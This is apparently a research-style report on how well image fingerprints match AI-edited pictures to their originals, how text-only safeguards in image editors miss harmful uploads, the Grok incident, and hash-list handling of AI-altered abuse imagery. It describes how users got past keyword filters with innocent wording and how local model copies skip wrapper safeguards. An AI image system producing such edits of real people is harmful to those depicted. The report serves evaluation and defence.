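PDQ's misses may be due more to later processing than to the edits themselves. After the edits, the researchers left some pictures as they were, compressed or shrank others, and slightly cropped about a quarter of them. Cropping is one of the changes PDQ handles worst, while three-quarters of the edits covered a tenth of the picture or less. PDQ missed the original for about a quarter of the pictures, roughly the same share as were cropped. That could be a coincidence, because PDQ's success rate also varied with the pictures. It found the original for 70.7% of the half that the researchers used for a later test, which implies about 78.5% for the other half.

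The results look much worse once a match has to pass a threshold. Kazempourradi and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of unregistered pictures would match something by mistake. SSCD's score passed in 99% of cases when an edit covered 1% of the picture, but in only 33% when it covered a quarter.

### Why the original can come first and still not match

A search returns a top result even when the picture is unrelated to anything on the list, so a service must also require a minimum similarity score to avoid flagging every upload. Suppose that minimum is 0.80, and an edited photograph scores 0.70 against its original and 0.40 against the next closest picture. The original ranks first by a wide margin, but the service reports no match.

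SSCD's training makes this more likely because it spreads the fingerprints of different images apart. An edited picture can lose a lot of similarity to its original and still be more similar to it than to any other picture. The threshold, however, depends on the most similar unregistered pictures, and product catalogues are full of near-copies. SSCD may give a photograph with a quarter of its area replaced about the same score against its original as it gives two different phone cases with the same artwork. No threshold could then match the edited photograph without also matching the phone cases. With fewer near-copies among innocent uploads, a service could set a lower threshold and match more of the edited pictures.

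The ranking alone is useful to an investigator who already suspects that a picture comes from a known collection, because they can compare the picture with the first few results. A platform can't do this for millions of uploads, nearly all of which have no original on the list.

### Locating the edit

Once someone has the original, software can line up the two pictures and show what changed. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on half of the edited pictures. The simplest, a slightly blurred comparison of pixel values, worked best at a fixed rate of false alarms. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of edited pixels found with the share of flagged pixels that were really edited. A perfect score is 1, and the comparison scored 0.75 overall, 0.93 for text labels and 0.84 for colour changes.

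Fills by the neural network were the hardest to locate, with a score of 0.56. The researchers say this is because a good fill of a plain background changes few pixels. If so, many of these edits should also barely affect a fingerprint of the whole picture, which may make them among the easiest to match to the original.

Locating an edit depends on finding the original first. When the researchers counted a picture as a failure whenever its original didn't rank first, the overall score fell from 0.75 to 0.73 with SSCD, 0.69 with DINOv2 and 0.53 with PDQ.

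### What an average similarity leaves out

Studies of generative models often report how similar two pictures are without testing whether a search through a list of pictures would find the original. In *CHORD*, a paper about watermarks for generated pictures, Fu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used DINOv2 to check that eleven ordinary edits had preserved the content. The similarity between original and edited pictures was at least 0.870 for all eleven, which included strong compression, a 5% crop and a 5-degree rotation.

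The same rotation changed 96% of the codes their image generator uses to store a picture. The generator divides a picture into 256 patches and represents each with one code from a fixed set of 16,384. A slight rotation moves the content of nearly every patch, so nearly every code changes, while DINOv2's description of the whole picture stays much the same. How much of a picture appears to survive therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

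A service can't work out a detection rate from a similarity of 0.870 unless it also knows how the scores vary from picture to picture and how high unrelated pictures score. The patch distances that Hill measured for commercial editing systems have the same limitation. Kazempourradi and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.95 from the larger DINOv2 model before they treated two catalogue pictures as duplicates on that score alone. A copy at 0.870 would fail that test, though most people would see the same picture. Their rule was for cleaning up a registry, not for matching uploads.

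### When a diffusion model redraws the whole picture

The largest of these studies of whole-picture edits is *Origin Identification for Text-Guided Image-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a million photographs from the collection behind the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, chose 5,000 as originals, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a plausible editing prompt for each. Seven openly available diffusion models then edited every original, producing 35,000 pictures. All seven used the method introduced in *SDEdit*, which adds noise to the encoded picture and then removes it, guided by the prompt.

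Wang and colleagues tested 19 existing neural networks as fingerprints by searching the full million for the original of each edited picture. All of them performed badly. AnyPattern, a copy detector designed to handle kinds of edit that were not in its training data, did best, ranking the original first for 25.7% of the edited pictures. SSCD did so for 12.5%, the winner of the 2021 contest for 5.0%, DINOv2 for 2.9% and CLIP for 1.8%.

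SSCD had scored 97.9% on the local edits. The list here was ten times longer, which makes it harder for the original to rank first, but that probably explains at most a small part of the drop. The contest winner's result is even more striking, because its average precision was 0.92 on the contest's own edits of photographs from this same collection. It had learned to match images despite crops, overlays and filters, but this did not carry over to pictures redrawn by a diffusion model.

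Wang and colleagues think each group of networks fails for a different reason. Networks trained to sort pictures into categories return other pictures from the same category. CLIP and similar models return pictures with a similar overall meaning. Copy detectors look for the particular alterations used in their training. A list of a million photographs includes many beaches and many dogs, so knowing the subject does little to single out one picture.

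DINOv2's result is surprising because its fingerprints reflect a picture's subject, which most edits preserve. But the fingerprint of an edited beach photograph can easily be closer to that of another beach than to that of its original. DINOv2 did much better in the product benchmark, where the edited pictures kept at least three-quarters of their area and the subject was usually a particular object.

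### SSCD's reputation

SSCD became a common choice for work on generative models because of a different task, checking whether a generator has reproduced one of its training pictures. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery* (2022) compared several detectors for this task. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that SSCD was among the best of them and did better than CLIP. It then used SSCD to compare pictures generated from real users' prompts with about 400 million training images. Some of the high scores came from pictures with simple textures that happened to look alike.

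A generator that reproduces a training picture may copy nearly all of it, sometimes almost perfectly. SSCD's success with such copies is therefore weak evidence that it can match a picture someone has deliberately changed. Wang and colleagues' test shows how large the difference in performance can be.

ICDiff, a 2024 project, also deals with generators that reproduce existing pictures, but treats copying as a matter of degree. Its developers used Stable Diffusion to make 40,000 pairs of pictures and had people grade each pair from 0 (no replication) to 5 (total replication). They then trained a network to estimate the likelihood of each grade, reasoning that a pair close to grade 4 can't be very far from grade 3. It did better on their test pairs than the alternatives they tried. Using it, they found that 10% to 20% of pictures from well-known diffusion models replicated something in an open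 gallery. This figure measures how often generators copy, not how often a matcher can trace a deliberate edit back to its source.

### Training a matcher on generative edits

One remedy is to train a network on edited pictures and their originals. Wang and colleagues did this with two million edited pictures, which they made by applying 20 prompts to each of 100,000 originals with Stable Diffusion 2. One network trained this way ranked the original first for 83.2% of new pictures edited with the same model, but for an average of 46.5% of those edited with the other six models.

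The network had partly learned the look of one generator. Each diffusion model leaves its own style of colour and texture. Wang and colleagues showed this by training a small classifier to identify which of the seven models had made a picture. It was right 95.9% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. A service can't know which model someone has used, and new ones appear constantly, so a matcher that works for only one generator has little practical value.

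Their own method starts from the compressed grid of numbers that a diffusion model's encoder produces. The more the diffusion model's noise estimate differs from the true noise, the further the edited picture moves from the original. Because the estimate depends on the text prompt, this difference includes the change the user asked for as well as error.

If $x$ is the encoded original and $\hat{x}$ is the encoded edited picture, Wang and colleagues look for a matrix $W$ that makes the two nearly the same:

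$$\hat{x}\,W\approx x\,W.$$

Multiplying by $W$ combines the numbers in the grid into new ones. A good $W$ keeps the combinations that editing tends to leave alone and discards those it tends to change. A matrix of zeros would also satisfy the equation, but it would give every picture the same result. The researchers therefore trained $W$ on triples of an edited picture, its original and an unrelated picture, adjusting it to bring the first two together and push the third away.

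They trained $W$ only on edits by Stable Diffusion 2. The table shows how often each method ranked the original first among the million photographs.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 2 | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output with no further training | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| Network trained on edited pictures | 83.2% | 46.5% |
| QAConv-GS, built to generalise | 74.9% | 72.3% |
| Encoder output multiplied by $W$ | 86.6% | 84.5% |

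With $W$, the method loses only about two percentage points on models it was not trained for. Training a separate matrix for each of those six models would have raised their average by about six points, to 90.4%, but using those matrices requires knowing which model edited the image.

QAConv-GS also generalises fairly well, but it compares detailed maps of two pictures instead of single lists of numbers. At the speeds in the paper, it takes about 0.05 seconds to compare one picture with a million others, while the method with $W$ takes about 0.00005 seconds. Some services could accept the slower speed, but the total time grows with both the number of pictures to compare against and the number of uploads.

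Wang and colleagues describe their method as theoretically guaranteed, offering one proof that a suitable $W$ exists and another that it carries over to other diffusion models. The first proof assumes that the diffusion model's noise estimate is almost equal to the true noise. If it were, the edited picture would be almost identical to the original and $W$ would hardly be needed, but comparing the encoder's output directly, without $W$, found fewer than half of the originals. The second proof relies on a regularity that the researchers observed in the matrices for these seven models. The proofs explain why the approach is sensible, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiment.

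A shared encoder does not explain why the method generalised, because the researchers found that the seven models' encoders differ. For one of the six other models, the encoded pictures had almost nothing in common with those from Stable Diffusion 2, and another uses a grid four times as large. The method gave nearly the same results when either of two other encoders replaced Stable Diffusion 2's. It also tolerated further damage to the edited pictures. For the other models, strong blur lowered mean average precision by 3.7 points and strong compression lowered it by 0.3 points. Each search has one correct answer, so this measure is the average of 1 divided by the original's rank, and an original in second place counts for half.

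### What the 84.5% does not cover

All seven models edit by adding noise to the source and then removing the noise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't extend to editors that work differently, including some that follow written instructions or take a picture as a reference. The theorems also appear not to cover FLUX.1 Kontext, which starts from pure noise and receives the source as a separate input. The results on six unseen models are therefore good evidence that the method generalises within one family of editors, but weak evidence about the instruction-following editors that many people now use.

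The 84.5% is also a ranking figure. Every edited picture in the test had its original on the list, and neither of the two measures that Wang and colleagues used involves a threshold. Applying a threshold can remove many correct matches. With SSCD, the original ranked first for 97.9% of local edits overall, but only a third of the largest edits passed the threshold. A ranking doesn't show the spread of scores for unrelated pictures, so we can't tell whether Wang and colleagues' method would lose more matches than SSCD or fewer.

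### Checking one pair of pictures

EditTrack (Jiang et al., 2025) starts from a suspicious picture and one possible source. It relies on an editor's tendency to produce similar results from the same picture and similar instructions. A captioning model describes both pictures, and the software combines the descriptions into an instruction. Each candidate editor then applies that instruction to both pictures. If one of the editors made the suspicious picture from that source, both of that editor's outputs should closely resemble the suspicious picture.

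The software compares each new version with the suspicious picture in six ways, covering layout, meaning and colour distribution. With five candidate editors, there are ten new pictures, so the comparisons produce 60 numbers. A small classifier uses these numbers to identify which editor made the suspicious picture or to label the pair as unrelated.

Jiang and colleagues tested EditTrack on pictures from five editors, four based on diffusion and one that builds a picture piece by piece. EditTrack recognised 98.4% of edited photographs and 97.2% of edited artworks. It correctly rejected 99% of 400 pairs in which neither picture came from the other, including pairs of frames from the same video and artworks in similar styles. EditTrack missed 11 of 500 edited pictures, and ten of those came from a single editor that takes only a written description of the desired change.

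General-purpose models that accept images did far worse in the same study. When simply asked whether the second picture came from the first, one model recognised about one edited pair in ten. Another, after extra training, recognised nearly all of the edited pairs but also wrongly matched about nine in ten of the unrelated ones. Both models were small by the standards of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

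To test EditTrack on an unfamiliar editor, Jiang and colleagues left one of the five editors out of training. They also changed the rule so that a pair counted as unrelated only if the classifier was confident enough, and doubtful pairs counted as edits by an unknown model. EditTrack then recognised 91% of the pictures made with the missing editor, but it also wrongly flagged about 22% of the unrelated pairs, up from 1%. That was about twice the 10% false-alarm rate the researchers had aimed for when they set the confidence level on 120 pairs.

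EditTrack catches most edits made by a model it wasn't trained on, but it also raises many false alarms. If a service used this version to compare each of a million innocent uploads with the closest listed picture, it would flag roughly 217,000 of them, assuming those pairs resemble the ones in the test. The researchers chose many of the test pairs for their similarity.

EditTrack also can't search a list of pictures. The instruction depends on both pictures being compared, so a service can't generate the new versions in advance. With five editors, checking one upload against a million pictures would mean generating ten million new ones. EditTrack makes more sense in a dispute where an artist already knows which work someone may have edited, or as a second check after a fingerprint has narrowed the list to a few candidates. In the second case, it can only confirm originals that the fingerprint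 has already found.

### PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

These studies tested only one of the three best-known hashes, PDQ, and only on edits to one region of a picture. Wang and colleagues tested 19 existing fingerprints, all neural networks, but none of those three hashes. EditTrack includes pHash, a relative of PDQ, among its six comparison methods. However, it uses pHash to compare a suspicious picture with a fresh re-edit, so the results don't show how often pHash would match an edited picture to its original.

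SSCD's 12.5% is a poor substitute for the missing PDQ figure. The encoder output that Wang and colleagues started from found 43% to 47% of the originals without any further training. That output is a grid in which each number describes one part of the picture. Its success suggests that many of the edited pictures kept their colours and layout roughly in place. PDQ records the layout of light and dark, so it might rank the original first more often than SSCD or DINOv2 did.

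PDQ might also do worse, because it has 256 bits to distinguish a million photographs, while the encoder output has 4,096 numbers, and because it ignores colour. Even if the original ranked first, an edit that randomised about a quarter of the hash's bits would, on average, push it past Meta's limit for a match.

PDQ's 74.6% on local edits can't be applied to whole-picture edits either. The local edits left at least three-quarters of the picture area untouched, apart from later compression or cropping, and the figure measures how often the original ranked first, not how often it matched.

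Even this limited reasoning is unreliable for PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. PhotoDNA's result would depend heavily on its unpublished threshold, as it did for resized pictures. NeuralHash's training resembles SSCD's, but this is weak evidence that it shares SSCD's weakness, because SSCD and the contest winner were also trained similarly and their results differed by more than a factor of two in Wang and colleagues' test.

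PDQ would be easy to test. It is free to use, and Wang and colleagues' 35,000 edited pictures already have known originals. Hashing the million reference photographs would take about nine hours on a single processor thread, at the 31 milliseconds per picture that Kazempourradi and colleagues measured. PhotoDNA would be harder to test because Microsoft licenses it only for child-safety work, so the organisations that use it would have to run the comparison themselves.

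## Why do text-prompt safeguards miss uploaded images?

A text filter in an image editor checks the user's written instruction but not the uploaded picture. If the words are harmless, the request passes, even when the picture shows abuse or a person who never agreed to the change. Checks on the picture itself can catch many of these requests, and the company that runs the editor is in the best position to make them because it receives the upload before a model redraws it. A platform that receives only the result has to rely on fingerprints, which often fail after an edit that changes the whole picture.

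### What each checkpoint can see

An image generator that accepts only text needs two checks, one on the prompt and one on the generated image. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a model that can also accept and transform images, so users can supply content in more ways and the service can check it at more points.

| Checkpoint | What a check can examine | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
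| Text prompt | The requested change, as far as the words describe it | The picture |
| Uploaded image | The picture before any editing | The change the user wants |
| Mask or reference image | The area to change, or an extra face, object or style | The combined result |
| Model | Every input at once | A way to refuse, unless the developer has added one |
| Output | The finished picture | Whether the person in it is real and has agreed |
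| Later sharing | The finished picture, its caption and reports from viewers | Usually the original picture and the instruction |

A mask is a plain shape that marks part of a picture, so it means nothing without that picture. A reference image and the picture the user wants to edit can each be acceptable on their own, but a service that examines them separately can't determine what they will produce together.

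The image model is the only component that always receives the full request, including any uploaded image, but a plain diffusion model has no step for refusing and generates a picture from whatever it receives. Some services therefore put a language model in front of it, which can refuse a request before image generation begins.

Video needs checks on many frames and often on sound. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists automated checks on prompts, output frames, audio transcripts and comments.

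### Why a better text filter doesn't close the gap

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, write an editing system as

$$R=S(I,T),$$

where $I$ is the uploaded image, $T$ is the text and $R$ is the response. A text filter computes its decision from $T$ alone, so it gives the same answer for every picture that arrives with the same words. Suppose 100,000 people send an identical routine instruction and 100 of them attach a harmful picture. The filter can approve all 100,000 requests or block them all, but no setting stops only the 100.

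The simplest text filter is a list of blocked words, but a user editing an image may not need any of them because the picture already shows the subject. A prompt classifier handles unusual wording better because it classifies the meaning of the whole sentence. It still receives only the sentence, so more training on text would not let it detect what the picture shows.

Concept erasure instead retrains the generator so that it no longer draws a certain thing when a prompt names it. This mainly changes how the model responds to the name, but in editing, the content can come from the picture. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a test of erasure methods, notes that the starting point an image editor makes from the source picture retains information about what the picture shows. According to a summary of earlier studies in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*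 (2026), erased concepts can return through inputs other than text, or after later training on unrelated material.

Erasure protects private individuals even less, because a developer can't know in advance whose photographs people will upload, and the upload supplies the face anyway.

Adding a separate check on the picture helps catch harmful uploads, but the two checks can still miss a harmful request even if neither makes a mistake. An ordinary portrait passes the picture check because nothing in it is harmful. The instruction passes the text check if it would be acceptable with most pictures, such as a drawing or a photograph of a consenting adult model. The harm comes from combining the two, so only a check that considers them together can find it before the model runs.

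### How often services refuse

Yang and colleagues directly compared the effects of words and pictures. They took 330 safe and 330 harmful pictures from an existing collection, split evenly across 11 categories such as violence, hate and sexual content. They paired every picture with the same nine instructions, so any difference in results between the safe and harmful pictures had to come from the pictures. Three instructions were neutral requests for routine corrections, three asked the system to obscure sensitive content, and three asked it to add or emphasise harmful content.

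The table shows how often two commercial systems, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT Image, refused.

| Picture | Instruction | Gemini | GPT Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Harmful | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Safe | Harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Harmful | Harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% |

Switching from a neutral to a harmful instruction raised the refusal rate by 59 to 76 percentage points. Switching from a safe to a harmful image raised it by about 14 to 16 points when the instruction was neutral, but by less than half a point when the instruction was harmful.

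Accepting a neutral request isn't always a failure. Someone may have good reason to correct the brightness of a violent news photograph, and Yang and colleagues call the right response debatable. They also recorded only whether the system returned a picture, not whether it was harmful. The refusal rates are therefore better evidence of what the systems respond to than of how much harmful content they produce.

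Sexual pictures were the main exception. GPT Image accepted only 14.8% of requests involving harmful sexual pictures, and Gemini accepted 24.4%. These figures pool nine instructions, six of them harmless. Even if every accepted request used a harmless instruction, GPT Image refused more than three-quarters of the harmless requests on these pictures, and Gemini more than three-fifths. The wording of the instructions can't explain those refusals, so both systems must have been reacting to the pictures. Yang and colleagues think this is because developers have been building classifiers for sexual images for over a decade.

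GPT Image did not react this way to hateful pictures. It accepted 68.1% of requests with harmful pictures in this category and 65.9% of requests with safe ones. The choice of test pictures may have contributed to this result, because the researchers picked the harmful pictures in each category that scored highest on OpenAI's moderation model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists hate as a category that the model detects only in text. A high score for a hateful picture therefore probably reflected violence or nudity in it, and the selection may have missed the clearest examples of hate.

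The companies' written policies poorly predicted what their systems would accept. Yang and colleagues read OpenAI's policy as explicitly covering political content and found no mention of it in Google's. Yet GPT Image accepted 70.4% of requests involving harmful political pictures, about twice Gemini's 34.8%.

The researchers also tried the nine instructions on 200 everyday photographs unrelated to the 11 categories. GPT Image refused 68.5% of the harmful instructions with these photographs, compared with 81.5% with the benchmark's own safe pictures, some of which had themes close to violence or other risks. Ordinary photographs apparently made the model less cautious. Some of that leniency may be reasonable, because the instructions had to fit any picture, and a request to emphasise harmful content makes little sense when the picture contains none.

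OpenAI has released several image models since these two, most recently the one described in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), and their refusal rates could be quite different.

### Checks that cover the picture

Four kinds of check can cover what a text filter misses, and each suits a different kind of upload.

| Check | Copy of a listed image | Unlisted harmful image | Ordinary photograph of a real person |
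|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching of uploads | Yes, if the copy is close enough | No | No |
| Classifier on uploads | Often | Often | No, because the photograph is harmless |
| Joint check of image and instruction | Often | Often | Yes, if it recognises the requested change as harmful |
| Classifier on outputs | If the result is still recognisably harmful | If the result is still recognisably harmful | If the result is recognisably harmful |

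Hash matching works best on the upload, before an edit can change the picture too much to match. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that use its models, recommends hash matching for known abuse material and classifiers for material that isn't on a hash list. A company needs both the matching software and access to a hash list, and not every supplier provides both.

Matching cannot catch the ordinary photograph. A looser threshold wouldn't help, because the photograph isn't a copy of anything on the list.

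Classifiers on uploads can find abuse images that aren't on hash lists, but general moderation tools don't always check for them. OpenAI's free moderation model has 13 categories and applies only six of them to images. Its category for sexual content involving minors covers text only. An explicit picture of a child might still trigger the general sexual category, but the company using the tool would not be warned that it shows a child. OpenAI states in its guide that the model is no substitute for dedicated detection of abuse material.

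OpenAI says it uses hash matching for known abuse images and has run a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, on uploads. In November 2026 it released its own classifier, free to approved organisations. OpenAI estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer uploads than its existing one while finding about as many abuse images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). By that estimate, a flag from the new tool is about twice as likely to be correct ($1/0.52 \approx 1.9$), but the comparison doesn't show how many abuse images both tools miss. At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed 72% of the new tool's high-confidence flags as previously unseen abuse material.

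Even these partial figures are unusual. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of such classifiers, whose makers published little evidence of how well they work. The approved organisations also need people to look at what the classifier flags. ROOST, a group that makes free safety software, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that approval depends on having a way to review and report flagged pictures.

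Of the four checks, only a joint check can recognise a harmful change to an ordinary photograph before the model makes it. In *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (2026), one version of a safeguard inferred the requested edit from the picture and the words together, then judged that edit. It rejected 65.0% of a set of unsafe requests, so about a third still got through. A version that could read only the text visible in the picture rejected 4.1%.

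### What OpenAI's system card reports

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a service with checks at most of these points. A language model first reviews the request and can refuse it. A second model, called a safety reasoning model, then examines all the text and images that go into the generator. The service also analyses uploads and prompts together for malicious edits, and the second model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

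OpenAI says it trained this second model to reason about "prompt intent and content policies". In its earlier card for Images 2.0, OpenAI mentioned only content policies when describing the equivalent model. The new wording suggests more attention to what the user is trying to do with a picture, although the earlier service also checked uploads.

The company tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the Sunburst model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. That last rate was 1.64% for Images 2.0, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

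The safeguards were much more reliable for sexual content than for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Only 10.4% of prompts for sexual content led to a safe picture, but the safeguards stopped 99.4% of the rest. For prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, they stopped about 78% of those that didn't lead to a safe picture. Yang and colleagues also found that sexual content was the best-covered category.

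These figures don't show how often an uploaded picture gets past the checks, because the card reports a single rate of 1.64% for "image-based requests", religious figures, compromising depictions of real people and other cases combined. The figures also can't be compared with Yang and colleagues' refusal rates, because OpenAI counted forbidden pictures that would have reached the user, while Yang and colleagues counted requests that the system accepted.

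Output checks have a drawback too, because they can block harmless images. OpenAI says people make four billion images a week with its products. If an output classifier wrongly blocked one in a thousand harmless images, it would block about four million a week.

A finished picture also lacks information that the upload provided. An output classifier may be unable to tell whether a realistic picture of an adult shows a real person or an invented one. This matters more for services that allow some sexual pictures than for those that forbid them all. A joint check can at least consider that the user uploaded a photograph of a person. Neither check can establish whether that person agreed, because consent isn't visible in a picture.

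### The Grok incident

In the largest known failure of this kind, people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit ordinary photographs of real people. Grok is available within the social network X and separately. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the most detailed official account. In July 2025 xAI introduced an image model that was better at preserving a person's face during editing. On 23 and 24 December it added an edit button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. Within days, users were turning photographs of women and children into sexualised images, and Grok's account on X was posting the results publicly.

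The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports put the number at 1.8 million for a similar period. The commissioner took no position on the total but concluded that such images were present, which the companies did not deny.

xAI already had several safeguards. It told the commissioner that it filtered inputs and outputs, partly with classifiers that looked for particular keywords, and that it used hash lists of known abuse material. The keyword checks failed because users chose words that seemed innocent. The hash lists couldn't have helped with a holiday photograph that nobody had reason to list. A good check on outputs could have caught the finished images whatever the users had typed, so the output filtering must have missed a great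 many.

The commissioner also criticised the planning. In its privacy assessment, xAI had rated the occasional creation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk, partly because of the safeguards already in place. It had not considered that large numbers of people might make them at once. X had assessed an older image model but didn't update the assessment for the new one until March 2026.

On 8 January, more than ten days after the companies began investigating, xAI stopped Grok's account on X from answering such requests and limited its image generation to paying subscribers. It extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January. X also announced location-based blocking for countries where such images are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. That measure depends on the user's location and does not assess the picture.

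X later told the commissioner that its violations had fallen by about half, but didn't make clear from what total. Figures from AI Forensics, another nonprofit, suggest a larger drop. It found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the Grok images it analysed from around the end of December, and in nearly 10% of those from mid-January. The companies had changed both the filters and who could use the tool, so the two samples don't show which measure was responsible. Minimal clothing is also a broader category than non-consensual sexual imagery.

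By June 2026 the companies had improved detection of minors in pictures and of requests to alter clothing, and were testing a system that uses a prompt's context. The commissioner welcomed these steps but found that the companies had not shown the changes worked. The companies rejected a recommendation to suspend the image tool until they could show this, but agreed to outside audits.

Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok's sexualised imagery in January 2026, partly to establish whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). The European Commission is also investigating, and Vergnolle argues that the outcome will show whether Europe can enforce its existing rules (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). In November 2026, two US state attorneys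 general sued several of Musk's companies, alleging that they avoided safeguards when designing and launching Grok (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026).

### Models on a user's own computer

None of these checks applies to a model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer. Yang and colleagues tested one such model both through its developer's commercial service and on their own hardware. The service blocked 61.9% of requests involving harmful sexual pictures, but few of the others. The copy on the researchers' hardware accepted all 5,940 requests in the benchmark, so all of the blocking came from software that the service had put around the model. Someone who downloads the model doesn't have to install that software.

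A developer can try to build restrictions into a model, for example by erasing concepts before release. But anyone with a copy can retrain it, and even training on unrelated data can bring back an erased concept. For pictures made with such a copy, the first check outside the user's control comes when someone uploads them to a platform, which usually has neither the original photograph nor the prompt.

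## How is matching used against AI-altered abuse images?

A hash list reliably catches an AI-altered abuse image only after someone has found that version, an analyst has confirmed it, and its hash has been added to the list. Until then, the altered version matches only if it still closely resembles a listed image. The number of confirmed AI-generated abuse images is rising quickly, but it doesn't measure how often matching fails, and there is little public evidence on the failure rate.

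### From a report to a match

When someone in Britain reports a web page to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), an analyst checks whether the picture on it is illegal under UK law. If it is, the IWF adds the page's address to one list and the picture's hash to another, and works to have the picture removed from the site.

Weeks later, someone uploads a resized copy to a platform that uses the hash list. The platform's software computes the copy's hash, finds that it is within the match threshold and blocks the upload. A reviewer may check the match, and the platform reports the user. US law requires companies to report to NCMEC any apparent abuse material they become aware of. NCMEC then refers the case to police in the relevant country.

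No analyst examines the images hashed through StopNCII and NCMEC's Take It Down service, so a platform that matches an upload to one of these hashes has to judge for itself what the upload shows.

The analyst also has to decide how realistic an AI-generated picture is. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, UK law treats a picture that people can't distinguish from a real photograph as a photograph, and its hash goes on the main list with those of other abuse images. A cartoon or an obviously computer-generated picture of abuse is also illegal, but the IWF puts it on a separate list of non-photographic images, so a platform that uses only the main list would not match it.

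### Where an altered version drops out

Whether a new AI image matches depends mostly on what it was made from.

| Uploaded picture | Closest entry on the list | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Light edit of a listed picture | The original | May match |
| Heavy edit of a listed picture | The original, but it looks quite different | Probably no match |
| New scene with a known victim's likeness | Other pictures of the same child | No match |
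| Edit of an ordinary photograph | None | No match |
| Picture made from a text prompt alone | None | No match |
| Copy of an AI image that an analyst has confirmed | That AI image | Matches if the copy is close enough |

Better fingerprints could help with heavy edits, but not with pictures made from ordinary photographs or text prompts.

The last row shows that an AI image can be matched again once an analyst has confirmed it. The software then treats it like any other listed picture, and platforms can recognise resized or recompressed copies.

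But the new entry covers only that version and close copies of it. The IWF has seen people generate large sets of pictures of the same child. If someone makes 50 pictures and no two are close enough to match, the list needs 50 new entries, and an analyst has to confirm each one. The IWF also reports that users can now use a model to combine parts of several pictures into a new, realistic scene. The combined picture might not match any of its source pictures, even if all of them are on the list.

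### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, as Pandey reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The monthly rate was therefore about 2.8 times as high as in 2025. The IWF's own review of 2025 gives a slightly higher total for that year, 4,586, which would make the increase 38%.

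These totals cover only still images that analysts assessed as realistic and illegal, not videos. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a combined total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, which implies about 3,400 videos. The IWF also recorded 81 non-photographic AI images that year but left them out of the main total.

The totals don't show the number of children either, because the same child may appear in many pictures. They also don't include every separate picture, because 180 of the AI images in 2025 were grids of several smaller pictures in one file, and the IWF counted each grid once.

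Some AI images are probably missing from the count because analysts took them for photographs. The IWF says its analysts used to notice an overly polished look, but by 2025 many AI images were grainy, badly lit and otherwise ordinary. These mistakes have little effect on matching, since a realistic picture goes on the same hash list whether a camera or a model made it, but they do affect the statistics. AI images made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, and the true share may have been higher.

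The rise could also partly reflect more reports from the public or more searching by analysts, because the count covers only pictures that were found and doesn't estimate how many exist.

None of these figures measures missed matches, and the IWF's 6,310 images could include thousands of them or hardly any. A missed match occurs when a matching system checks an altered copy of a listed image and fails to recognise it. The IWF's total combines altered copies of listed images with pictures made from ordinary photographs and pictures that never had a source. It also includes pictures from websites that may not check uploads at all.

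### Young people reporting pictures of themselves

The IWF and the helpline Childline run Report Remove, a service where people under 18 in the UK can report nude or sexual pictures of themselves. Since 2025 they have been able to say whether they believe a picture is fake, which includes AI-generated or otherwise digitally edited pictures. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives the results.

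| Reports with at least some imagery the child believed was faked | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 397 | 420 |
| Reports with imagery that met the legal threshold | 221 | 268 |

Monthly reports roughly doubled. The share that met the legal threshold rose from 56% to 64%, although this may be due more to which pictures children report than to which pictures are in circulation.

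The IWF says analysts "confirmed" the pictures in the lower row, but they confirmed only that the imagery was illegal. The claim that it was fake still comes from the child, and a report counts even if only some of its pictures are suspected fakes. A child is often well placed to know whether a picture is fake, because they would remember whether anyone had taken such a picture, but they are less likely to know whether someone used an AI model or ordinary editing software. The figures are therefore good evidence that more children are reporting manipulated pictures of themselves, and weaker evidence about how people made them.

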